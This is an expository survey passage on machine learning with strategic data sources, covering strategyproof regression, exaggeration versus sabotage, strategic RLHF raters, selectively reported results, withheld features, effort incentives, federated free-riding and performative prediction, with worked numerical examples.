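The learner wants a low average of these losses but has to ask the sources for the labels. In one example, a search engine pays people to rate results. For the query "jaguar", an animal lover may give the car maker's site an absurdly low score, and a car enthusiast may retaliate.

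Suppose first that each source cares about a single input and supplies its label. Minimising the total absolute error is then group strategyproof for any convex class of models (one that contains every weighted average of its members, as linear models do), if the learner breaks ties by a suitable fixed rule. The median is the special case in which the model predicts the same number for everyone. With squared error, or any other convex loss that grows faster than linearly, a source can gain by lying for some sets of labels, unless the model can fit every point exactly.

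The difference comes from how strongly each point pulls on the model. Under squared error, the pull is proportional to the distance between the label and the prediction, so a source can pull harder by moving its label further away. The pull under absolute error is the same at any distance.

This protection disappears when a source holds several points. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one source has the labels 1, 1 and 0, another has 0, 0 and 1, and the model must predict a single constant. The labels are tied at three each, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0, so the first source's average error is 2/3. If that source reports 1, 1 and 1, the model switches to 1 and the source's true error falls to 1/3.

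The first source replaced its own mixed data with the constant that suited it best. A method called project-and-fit does this for every source. It fits a model to each source's data separately, relabels the data with that model's predictions, and then fits one model to all the relabeled data. When the model is a constant, or a line through the origin with one input, the method is group strategyproof and its total absolute error is at most three times the lowest possible.

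The error can come close to that limit. For example, there may be 101 sources with 101 labels each, where 51 sources each have 51 ones and 50 zeros, and the other 50 have only zeros. Project-and-fit changes every label from the first 51 sources to 1, so most labels are now 1 and the model predicts 1. Its total error on the original labels is 7,600, while predicting 0 would have given 2,601.

No strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a factor below three in these cases. A source with 51 ones out of 101 has the same favourite constant as a source with only ones. If the learner gave the first source less influence, that source would report only ones. The learner therefore has to ignore how strongly each source prefers its favourite, even though it needs that information to do better.

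Project-and-fit fails even for straight lines with an intercept. Dekel and colleagues conjectured that for linear models with two or more inputs, when each source has at least three points, the only strategyproof methods that can produce every model are dictatorships, which always fit the data of one particular source. Charging each source for the model's errors on everyone else's data would restore honesty under any loss function. But groups of sources can collude to cheat this scheme, and collecting money from internet users is often impractical.

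### Fitting a line without inviting lies

Minimizing absolute error is one way to fit a line to sources with one point each. *Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression* (Perote and Perote-Pena, 2003) proposed a family of others, which pick a line using medians of the angles between pairs of points. In these models the input $x$ is public and only the label $y$ is private. For instance, a trade union that sets wages may know the hours worked in each firm but have to ask about profits.

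In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) found a mistake in the proof and built counterexamples. In one of them, a source at $x=4$ has a true value of 3, and the method fits the flat line $y=1$. If the source understates its value as 1.8, the line becomes $y=0.1x+1.4$, which raises the prediction at $x=4$ from 1 to 1.8, closer to the true value.

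Some methods in the family survive, including the *resistant line*, which statisticians already used because it resists outliers. It splits the sources by their public $x$ into a left group and a right group, and picks the line for which the median residual (the label minus the prediction) is zero in each group.

A geometric argument shows why nobody can cheat this method. Suppose a coalition's lies replace the old line with a new one. Two lines cross at most once, so in at least one of the groups the new line lies entirely above or below the old one. Say it lies above in the left group. At least half of that group had values on or below the old line. If all of them had reported honestly, their values would now be strictly below the new line, and the median residual could not be zero. So at least one of them lied, and the new line is further from her true value than the old one was. She is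 worse off and would not have joined the coalition.

Chen and colleagues generalised the method to $d$ inputs with $d+1$ groups of sources, using a theorem related to the ham sandwich theorem, which says that one straight cut can halve several objects at once. The groups must be well separated in their public inputs. With two or more inputs, it is unknown whether such groups always exist with a fixed share of the sources in each, so the fitted model might depend on very few people.

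Strategyproofness can increase error here too. For some sets of inputs, no strategyproof method can guarantee less than twice the squared error of ordinary least squares. Minimising absolute error is known only to keep squared error within a factor of $n$ of that benchmark for $n$ sources, and Chen and colleagues left open whether another strategyproof method does better.

### Letting the sources lie

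Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, worked out what happens when a learner keeps least squares and accepts that people will exaggerate. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which no source can gain by changing its own.

Suppose the office manager uses the mean and the dial runs from 10 to 30. The equilibrium requests are 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30. Everybody who wants a colder room asks for the minimum, everybody who wants a warmer one asks for the maximum, and the mean is 20, the same as the median of the true wishes. The two match only because of the dial's range. If the dial went up to 40, the requests would be 10, 10, 10, 40 and 40, and the room would be at 22.

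Hossain and Shah proved that least squares and many related methods always have an equilibrium when reports are bounded, and that all equilibria lead to the same model. They also proved that some strategyproof method would produce that model from honest data, so a learner gains nothing by tolerating lies. The lender with a cutoff of 0.7 did benefit from letting applicants shift their scores, but only because unqualified applicants could not shift theirs far enough, and it would lose that benefit if anyone could report any number.

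Tolerating exaggeration also rewards shrewder people. If the person who wants 26 degrees is the only one who thinks of exaggerating, and asks for 30, the mean is 21.8 instead of 21. With a median, she would gain no such advantage over her more trusting colleagues.

A misreport can multiply the error many times while barely moving the estimate, if the error under honest reporting was almost zero. Suppose that 99 sources have a true value of 1 and one has 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. The honest mean is 0.9999. If the last source reports 0, the mean moves by less than 0.01, to 0.99, but the total squared error is 100 times larger. Hossain and Shah showed that a single strategic source among $n$ can always raise the worst-case error by a factor of order $n$, and that for regression lines the factor has no limit.

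### Exaggeration compared with sabotage

This example compares self-interested and malicious sources that supply the same share of the data. The 101 sources have true values 0, 1, 2, ..., 100, and can only report values in that range. The learner wants to estimate the centre, 50. The ten sources with values from 61 to 70 are either self-interested, each wanting an estimate close to its own value, or malicious, wanting the estimate to be as wrong as possible. The trimmed mean in the table drops the ten lowest and ten highest reports before averaging.

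| Behaviour of the ten | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Self-interested | 53.4 | 53.7 | 50 |
| Malicious | 43.5 | 42.5 | 40 |

The self-interested sources push the estimate towards their own values, so anyone who knows roughly what they want can predict the direction of the error. The saboteurs choose whichever direction does more harm. Their honest values were above the centre, so reporting 0 distorts the data more than reporting 100, and they all report 0.

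A self-interested source also stops when she has what she wants. If reported values had no limit, a single source with a true value of 61 would report 1,172 to bring the mean to exactly 61, whereas a single saboteur could move the mean to a million.

A method can resist sabotage and still encourage lying, as the trimmed mean does. It discards the most extreme reports, so a few saboteurs cannot move it arbitrarily far, but it rewards exaggeration slightly more than the plain mean does. The median removes the reason to exaggerate and also limits what saboteurs can do while they are in the minority. But it can be less accurate than the mean against them. Here the median ends up 10 points off, compared with 6.5 for the mean, because the bounded scale already limits how far saboteurs can move the mean and few true values lie near the centre.

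For fitting a line, the resistant line protects against both exaggeration and sabotage, as long as saboteurs hold less than half of the points in each group. If the groups are the left and right thirds of the data, saboteurs need only a sixth of all the points to take over one group. If sources only exaggerate, there is no such threshold, because the method stays strategyproof even when every source is self-interested.

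### Raters who train language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to these comparisons, and train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater with strong political views, for example, may care how the finished model behaves and can use her ratings to influence it.

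*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pooling the comparisons of raters who disagree amounts to something like a Borda count, a voting rule under which voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. With three answers, a Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Answer A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

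Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a model of such raters. Each answer has a list of features $\phi$, and rater $i$ values it at $\theta_i\cdot\phi$, where $\theta_i$ holds her weights on the features. When she compares two answers, she picks the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i\cdot\phi_0}}{e^{\theta_i\cdot\phi_0}+e^{\theta_i\cdot\phi_1}}.$$

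A strategic rater answers as if she had different weights so that the final model will suit her true ones. The learner tries to find the model with the highest average value across raters.

Their simplest example has two features, which one could call thoroughness and warmth. The first rater cares only about thoroughness and the second only about warmth. Answer $a$ has half a unit of each, and answer $b$ has three-quarters of a unit of thoroughness and no warmth. Honest ratings favour $a$, with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes thoroughness, the learner picks $b$. The first rater's value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

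One strategic rater can do far more harm than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a case in which she destroys nearly all the value by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, but that comes with an answer she slightly prefers. The case depends on the other raters' preferences being so weak that together they count for no more than she does. If they felt as strongly as she claims to, she could not outvote them.

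#### What truthful ratings cost

Their main negative result is that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns the problem into an election and uses Allan Gibbard's theorem that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more options must be a lottery over rules that each either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

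Suppose that ten raters each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1, and that all ten value the same second choice at almost 1. They value every other answer at nearly nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of almost 10. A method that follows one rater, even one drawn at random, picks that rater's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. If there are many answers, a rule restricted to two fixed options will seldom include the shared second choice.

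Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the learner can set the model's average level of each feature independently of the others. The only choice for each feature is then whether to have more or less of it, which a median can settle. Their method estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons, computes a range of plausible values around each estimate, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

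With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, if her comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. Four times as many comparisons halve the temptation. The shortfall from the best average value is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

leaving out logarithms and the coverage of the data. The second term grows with the number of raters, so doubling $k$ means that each rater has to label four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

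Both assumptions behind this bound are strong. Features of real answers are seldom independent. For example, thorough answers are usually long. The first term also shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean weight as the number of raters grows, which doesn't happen in skewed populations. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +5, the mean is +1.4 but the median stays at −1 with any number of raters. The learner would then suppress a feature that adds value on average. The same loss occurs in project-and-fit, where the learner also can't account for how strongly sources feel.

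#### Voting on each prompt

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the choices that the finished model will face, and treats each as a choice between two answers. It summarises a model by its *impact*, a vector $\psi$ that records which features the model's choices deliver on average. The model's value to rater $i$ is then $\theta_i\cdot\psi$.

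A method is strategyproof exactly when the other raters' reports alone determine the menu of impacts available to each rater, and the method gives her the one she likes best. One such method uses each rater's reported weights to infer her vote on every prompt, then follows the majority. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating, because votes don't reflect how strongly they prefer an answer. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this method out, because each vote has only two options. But the majority can choose an answer that hurts the raters overall, for example when six gain 0.1 each and four lose 1 each.

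Another strategyproof method picks a rater at random and follows her preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can have the same expected impact as this lottery, exactly or as closely as one likes, so a developer would not have to deploy one rater's favourite model. They assume that the learner receives each rater's weights directly, rather than the noisy comparisons that Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with.

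#### Lies and unsettled opinions

These theorems describe what a rater could gain by lying, but not how many raters try it. To find unreliable ratings, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and giving less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model's answers. This should catch careless users, but a strategic user could avoid detection by rating most answers honestly and lying only on the topic she cares about.

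Ratings can also be slanted without any lying. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two collections of human ratings and found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions, so they don't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points. Strategyproof methods give raters no reason to hide their preferences, but they don't address this problem because they assume that raters have stable preferences to report.

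## Sources who choose what to share and how much effort to spend

A rater who misreports her preferences gives the learner false data. A firm that runs ten trials of a product and submits only the best one gives the learner a true but misleading result. A worker paid to take measurements may report them honestly but make little effort to get them right, because accuracy takes time.

### The best of ten trials

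Suppose a firm runs ten trials of its product and submits only the one with the highest result. If each trial measures the product's effect with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 unit, the submitted result overstates the effect by 1.54 units on average. A learner who assumes independent sampling takes that result at face value. More data of this kind doesn't correct the error, because if a thousand firms with equally good products do the same, the average of their reports will still be about 1.54 units too high.

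A learner who knows the firm's aim and the number of trials can subtract 1.54. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59, so the selected result is more informative than a single trial picked at random. Seeing all ten trials would be better, since the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.32.

An adversary would submit whichever trial was furthest from the truth, in either direction. A learner who prepares for an adversary leaves the firm's exaggeration uncorrected, because subtracting 1.54 would double the average error if the firm had submitted its lowest result.

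The same correction works for approvals. Suppose a regulator approves a product if a useless one would do as well in a trial no more than 5% of the time. A firm that can report the best of ten trials gets a useless product approved with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. To bring this back to 5%, the regulator has to lower its threshold to about 0.5%. A product with a true effect of 2 units then passes 96.5% of the time with the best of ten trials, compared with 64% under the original threshold with one honestly reported trial.

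This correction depends on knowing how many trials the firm ran. If it ran a hundred, subtracting 1.54 leaves the estimate about one unit too high, and if it ran only one, the estimate is 1.54 units too low.

The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the highest score about two standard errors too high, though some of the winner's lead may have been real. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, want the site to limit how many versions a company can test at once and to publish every score permanently,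 which would let readers see how many attempts lay behind each result.

### Choosing a rule for selected samples

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, study a learner who announces a rule for accepting or rejecting a source. The source then picks $m$ of its $n$ samples to submit, but can't alter or invent any. In their main example, a professor wants the head of department to interview a candidate. The head has time to read only a few of the candidate's papers, so the professor chooses the ones most likely to persuade the head.

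When the source submits a single sample, it gets accepted if at least one of its $n$ samples meets the rule. If each sample does so with probability $p$, the chance of acceptance is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table applies this to candidates with 50 papers each, when the head reads one paper and accepts the candidate if it is strong.

| Share of strong papers | Random paper: good candidate accepted | Random paper: weak candidate accepted | Chosen paper: good candidate accepted | Chosen paper: weak candidate accepted |
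|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 5%, weak 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 92% | 22% |
| Good 95%, weak 5% | 95% | 5% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The professor's selection helps the head when strong papers are rare, because he finds them for her. But she learns very little from the chosen paper if strong papers are so common that almost every weak candidate has at least one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an odd remedy for the second case. The head can add a requirement unrelated to quality that one paper in twenty meets, such as a rule about the 42nd letter of the text. The professor then has only two or three papers to choose from instead of 50. A good candidate still gets in 92% of the time, but a weak one only 12%.

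For a single sample, the best rule accepts those that are much more likely to come from a good source than from a bad one. Let $r$ be the highest ratio between these two likelihoods for any sample. As $n$ grows, the chances $p_g$ and $p_b$ of accepting a good and a bad source under the best rules approach the curve

$$p_g=1-(1-p_b)^r.$$

In the second row of the table, $r$ is 19, so a head who wants to accept 95% of good candidates has to accept about 15% of weak ones. Only the kind of sample that best distinguishes good candidates from weak ones matters, however rare it is, because a source with enough samples will have one to show.

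Scoring each sample and asking for the $m$ best can fail when $m$ is between 1 and $n$. Suppose papers are poor, decent or excellent. A good candidate's papers are decent 10% of the time and excellent 90% of the time, while a weak candidate's are poor 80% of the time and decent or excellent 10% of the time each. The professor has three papers and submits two. The best rule that never rejects a good candidate accepts two decent papers or two excellent ones, but not one of each. A good candidate always has a matching pair, because the three papers are of only two kinds. Weak candidates are accepted 5.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% if the head also accepted mixed pairs. Under this rule, a professor with two decent papers and one excellent one has to leave out the excellent one.

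A follow-up, *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, gives the exact conditions under which a learner can tell good sources from bad ones when the sources may also modify their samples.

Samples also cost money to collect. In the model of *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a firm knows how well its product works, sees the regulator's threshold, and decides whether to apply and how much data to collect. Firms with better products expect to gain more, so a suitable threshold deters those with the worst products from applying. For example, if a trial costs 10, approval is worth 100 and a useless product passes 5% of the time, testing a useless product brings in only 5 per trial on average, so a firm that knows its product is useless won't run any trials. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers a menu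 of tests at different prices, so that a firm's choice reveals how likely it thinks its product is to work.

### Hiding part of a record

People can also choose which parts of their own record to share. Applicants to American colleges can take either of two admissions tests, the SAT or the ACT, and those who take both can hide the lower score. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that a college can't tell applicants who hide a score from those who took only one test. If everyone had taken both, the college could reject anyone who left a score out.

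Suppose past records show that applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score usually do well, but those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score don't. If the college accepted the first group, applicants in the second would hide their SAT scores and be accepted too. It therefore has to judge the two groups together, and may reject both.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a rule truthful if hiding a feature never improves the result. Hiding one feature and then another is the same as hiding both at once, so this manipulation graph is transitive. Restricting the learner to truthful rules therefore doesn't reduce accuracy. One of their methods uses logistic regression in which no feature has a negative value or a negative weight. A missing value counts as zero, so hiding a feature can't raise anyone's score. Another method trains several classifiers on different sets of features and accepts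 anyone whom at least one classifier accepts. A classifier rejects applicants who lack a feature it needs, so reporting more features never hurts an applicant. Their third method computes the most accurate truthful rule for the training data, but it overfits when there are many features.

They tested the methods on credit records from four countries, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted a fifth of the values at random and then simulated applicants who hid whatever hurt their chances. On the Polish data, with all features sorted into categories, they tested ordinary logistic regression with each gap filled by a typical value. Its accuracy was 78.3% with honest applicants but 50.3% with strategic ones, who could replace a bad value with a typical one by hiding it. The version without negative weights scored 77.3% in both cases.

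Ordinary methods sometimes worked well by chance. With only four features from the Polish data and strategic applicants, filling in missing values scored 66.0%, while the best truthful method scored 65.9%. The filled-in values happened to count against applicants, so most had no reason to hide anything. Truthful rules may make it harder for people who really lack some of the data, such as immigrants without a credit history, to get accepted.

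An adversary who could hide any feature would hide them all and make every applicant look the same. Under a worst-case analysis, the records would therefore seem useless, although applicants with good records want the lender to see them.

### Paying for careful work

The sources discussed so far already had the data and chose how much of it to share. Often a source has to produce the data first, and the buyer can't see how much effort the source puts in. *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2014) shows how to pay for accuracy without observing either the effort or the truth.

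A worker gets an input $x$ and spends effort $e$ to estimate the unknown value $f(x)$. Her estimate $y$ is right on average and has a variance $v(e)$ that shrinks as she works harder. The buyer fits a model to everyone else's data, uses it to predict $f(x)$, and pays her

$$c-d\,(y-\text{prediction})^2.$$

Her errors are independent of the other workers', so the expected squared gap is $v(e)+g$, where $g$ is the expected squared error of the prediction. She can't affect $g$, so she picks the $e$ that maximises $c-d\,(v(e)+g)-e$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $-d\,v'(e)=1$. To get a particular effort $e$, the buyer sets $d=-1/v'(e)$ and then chooses $c$ so that the expected payment just covers that effort.

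Suppose five surveyors measure the same distance. A measurement has variance $1/e$ after $e$ hours of work, and each surveyor values an hour of her time at 1. The buyer wants four hours from each, so $d=16$. Each measurement then has variance 0.25 and the average of the other four has variance 0.0625, so the expected deduction is $16\times0.3125=5$. With $c=9$, a surveyor who works four hours is paid 4 on average, which just covers her time. If the others still work four hours, she would lose 9 on average by working one hour and 2.8 by working nine.

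Four hours is her best choice even if the others are lazy. Their laziness makes the prediction worse and lowers her expected pay by the same amount however hard she works. The buyer gets the same accuracy at the same price as he would if he could dictate everyone's effort and pay only for the hours worked. Cai and colleagues proved this for linear regression and several other methods.

The scheme requires the buyer to know how each worker's accuracy depends on her effort, and it requires workers to accept negative payments. In the example, a surveyor owes the buyer money if her measurement is more than 0.75 from the prediction, which would happen about 18% of the time with normally distributed errors. Because the scheme rewards agreement with the others, all five surveyors could also agree on a number beforehand, do no work, and each collect the full 9.

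A lazy worker's errors don't push the estimate in any particular direction, so they partly cancel out, and the buyer can reduce them by paying for more effort. If the workers were adversaries, paying more for accuracy would be pointless, and the buyer would instead look for an estimator that limits the damage from false reports.

### Accuracy as a public good

Sometimes the sources want an accurate model, as when patients contribute records to research that may improve their own treatment. The model is then a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who contributed. Each source alone bears the effort or loss of privacy involved in providing her data, but she gets only part of the benefit it produces.

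Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources*, worked out how much accuracy this costs. In the simplest case, $n$ sources estimate a single number. Source $i$ chooses a precision $\ell_i$, which is one divided by the variance of her report, at a cost of $\ell_i^{\,p}$. Everyone also suffers a loss equal to the variance of the combined estimate, so she minimises

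$$\ell_i^{\,p}+\frac{1}{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_n}.$$

At the equilibrium where everyone chooses the same $\ell$, a little more precision costs her exactly as much as it saves her:

$$p\,\ell^{\,p-1}=\frac{1}{(n\ell)^2}.$$

Solving this shows that $\ell$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(p+1)}$. Because each report becomes less precise as $n$ grows, the variance of the combined estimate falls only in proportion to $n^{-(p-1)/(p+1)}$. It would fall in proportion to $1/n$ if each source's precision stayed fixed.

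| Number of sources | Fixed precision | Quadratic cost ($p=2$) | Linear cost ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The table gives the variance of the combined estimate relative to that of a single source. With linear costs, the estimate from a million sources is no more precise than the estimate from one. Linear costs arise naturally, for example when a source repeats a measurement and reports the average, since twice as many measurements give twice the precision.

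The same happens in linear regression. If multiplying the variance by $a$ multiplies the sources' loss by $a^q$, each source's precision shrinks like $n^{-(1+q)/(p+q)}$ and the loss falls like $n^{-q(p-1)/(p+q)}$. Roussillon and colleagues also derived bounds for sources with different costs. If all costs rise faster than linearly at a suitable minimum rate, the estimate still converges to the truth, but more slowly than the standard rate.

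Cooperation would greatly reduce the total cost. With 100 sources and linear costs, total precision in equilibrium is 1, so the variance is also 1. Supplying the precision costs 1 and each of the 100 sources bears a loss of 1 from the variance, so the total cost is $1+100=101$. If each source supplied ten times as much precision, the variance would fall to 0.1 and the total cost to $10+10=20$. But any one source would then gain by contributing nothing, since she would save her full cost and the variance would barely rise.

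Linear costs also lead some sources to contribute nothing. At equilibrium, the sources as a group distribute their effort as a statistician would when designing the most informative experiment. For fitting a straight line, the effort goes to the two ends of the range, so sources in the middle leave the work to those at the ends.

All the reports here are honest and right on average, so even a noisy one adds a little information when weighted by its precision. An analyst who treated the sources as adversaries might discard the noisiest reports and lose that information. The analyst should instead make contributing easier or reward precision.

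### Free-riding in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Each party computes updates from its own records and sends only those updates to a central server. Hospitals might train a diagnostic model this way. Labelling records and computing updates cost money, and every hospital receives the finished model, so each is tempted to let the others do the work.

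Many models of this problem treat all data as interchangeable. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested this assumption on the handwriting of two people. With the total number of training samples fixed, recognition of the first person's handwriting was more accurate when more of the samples came from her. In their own model, each party therefore has its own distribution of cases and wants to reach a target accuracy on it. A party gains nothing from improvement beyond its target.

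Suppose 98% of the patients at Alice's clinic have condition A and 2% have condition B, while Bob's clinic has the reverse. A model trained on their pooled data can recognise a condition reliably only if the data includes a case of it. Each clinic wants an error of at most 1% on its own patients, with 95% confidence, so each needs the data to include both conditions. If each contributes one random case, the data includes both conditions 96% of the time, which satisfies both clinics. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 random cases to have at least a 95% chance of including condition B.

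Both outcomes are equilibria. If each contributes one case, neither can stop without missing its own target. If Alice contributes 149, she can't cut back and Bob has no reason to start. In other examples, the parties keep changing their contributions. Procaccia and colleagues describe three parties who each need data that one of the others has. Once the second contributes, the first can stop, which leaves the third short of data. The third then contributes, so the second can stop, which leaves the first short, and the cycle continues. An equilibrium still exists if the parties choose their contributions at random.

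Even the best equilibrium can use more samples than necessary, because a party that has already met its own target contributes nothing, although its data may be very useful to another party. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the ratio of the samples used in the best equilibrium to the fewest that would satisfy everyone has no upper limit. In their examples, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the parties will tolerate, so it may be modest for realistic targets.

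#### Payments that restore cooperation

A central planner could tell each party how many samples to contribute. Finding the plan that uses the fewest samples is NP-hard, but when there are finitely many candidate models, a linear program can find a plan whose total is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. In a test on handwritten characters with between 5 and 50 candidate models, the program's plans used 1.67 to 4.24 times as many samples as necessary.

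The planner also needs to know each party's distribution of cases, and a party might lie about this to get a smaller quota. The proposed remedy is to refund everyone's costs. If party $i$ contributes $m_i$ samples at a cost of $c_i$ each, it receives

$$c_i m_i + C_i,$$

where $C_i$ doesn't depend on anything the party reports. The size of its quota no longer matters to it, so all it wants is a model that meets its target. Telling the truth guarantees this, and a lie could only put it at risk. For two parties and under some technical conditions, this is the only strategyproof payment that depends on a party's report solely through the contributions the planner computes.

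The refunds need funding, and the planner can recover some of the money by making $C_i$ negative, which amounts to charging an entry fee. In the clinic example, either party would rather pay any fee below the cost of 149 samples than train a model alone. The planner must also know what a sample costs each party and check that the parties contribute what they promised.

Other proposals reward contributors with a better model instead of money. *Self-Interested Agents in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Vijayan and Low, 2024) proposes a scheme in which parties share raw data with a central arbiter, but each decides which part to share. The arbiter trains one model, estimates how useful each party's data was, and gives every party a copy with added noise that depends on its contribution. This avoids the cost of refunds, but it deliberately gives some parties a worse model than the one the arbiter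 already has. Shao considers training that takes many rounds, where a party may leave as soon as the model is good enough for it. The standard method of averaging everyone's updates doesn't prevent harmful departures, so Shao proposes a different way of combining the updates.

Treating the parties as adversaries could make matters worse. A common defence against malicious parties is to discard updates that differ from the rest. With ten clinics like Alice's and one like Bob's, that defence might discard the updates from Bob's clinic, which has most of the cases of condition B. It would also do nothing about free-riders, because they send no harmful updates to discard.

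## Sources that respond over time or act together

Most of the remedies so far require the learner to know what its sources want, or how hard it is for them to change their data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) requires neither. It describes the sources by a *distribution map*, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution $D(\theta)$ of the data that arrives once that model is in use.

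A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. This can happen when loan applicants adjust their data, but also when drivers switch to a road because a forecast predicted light traffic, or when borrowers default because a bank thought they might and charged them more interest. Those borrowers gain nothing by defaulting, but their defaults still change the bank's data.

### Stable and optimal models

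The loss that matters to the learner is the loss on the data its own model brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(\theta;z).$$

An *optimal* model minimises this quantity. In strategic classification, it is the rule that a leader in a Stackelberg game would choose. A *stable* model $\theta_S$ only has to be the best model for the data that $\theta_S$ itself produces:

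$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(\theta;z).$$

A learner that retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. If predictions had no influence, 70% of the risky borrowers and 30% of the safe ones would default. The bank predicts a default rate of $0.5+\theta$ for risky borrowers and $0.5-\theta$ for safe ones, and sets interest rates to match. Each percentage point that a prediction moves away from 50% shifts the true rate a fifth of a point in the same direction.

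The stable model has $\theta=0.25$. It predicts that 75% of the risky group and 25% of the safe group will default, and exactly those shares do. The optimal model has $\theta=1/3$. It predicts 83% and 17%, but 77% and 23% default. Although its predictions are wrong for both groups, its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Under the optimal model, higher interest rates make the risky group more likely to default and lower rates make the safe group more likely to repay, so both groups' outcomes are easier to predict.

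In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this second route to a low error *steering*, as opposed to learning. Here the bank steers nearly two more in every hundred risky borrowers into default.

### What repeated retraining does

Firms usually deal with changing data by retraining. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is squared error, and the data has a mean of $1+L\theta$ when $\theta$ is in use. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so each round of retraining gives

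$$\theta_{t+1}=1+L\,\theta_t .$$

| Response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L=0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| $L=1.2$ | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 |
| $L=-1.2$ | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 1.59 |

With $L=0.5$, the distance to the stable model at 2 halves every round. With $L=1.2$, the stable model is at −5, but the distance to it grows by a fifth every round, so the sequence diverges. A negative $L$ describes self-defeating forecasts, like the traffic forecast. At $L=-1.2$, the model swings more and more widely around the stable value of 0.45.

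Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. In the notation of later work, retraining converges if

$$\rho=\frac{L\beta}{\alpha}<1 .$$

Here $L$ limits how far the data can move per unit change in the model. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average shift in the data that would turn one into the other. $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data or the model can change the slope of the loss, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\rho$. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are equal, so $\rho$ depends only on $L$.

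If the loss does not curve upward, retraining can fail however weak the response is. It also fails if the response jumps. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some published forecast will come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

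Individual applicants do respond in jumps, since a slightly higher cutoff can make a person give up altogether. In the example of applicants who can raise their scores by up to 0.2, suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 0.50 and retrains in steps of 0.01. The unqualified applicants with true scores between 0.30 and 0.50 all report exactly 0.50. In the new data, a cutoff of 0.51 would appear to keep them out while rejecting few qualified applicants, so the lender adopts it, and applicants raise their reported scores to match. This repeats until the cutoff reaches 0.60, when half of the people bunched at the cutoff are qualified and raising it further no longer seems worthwhile.

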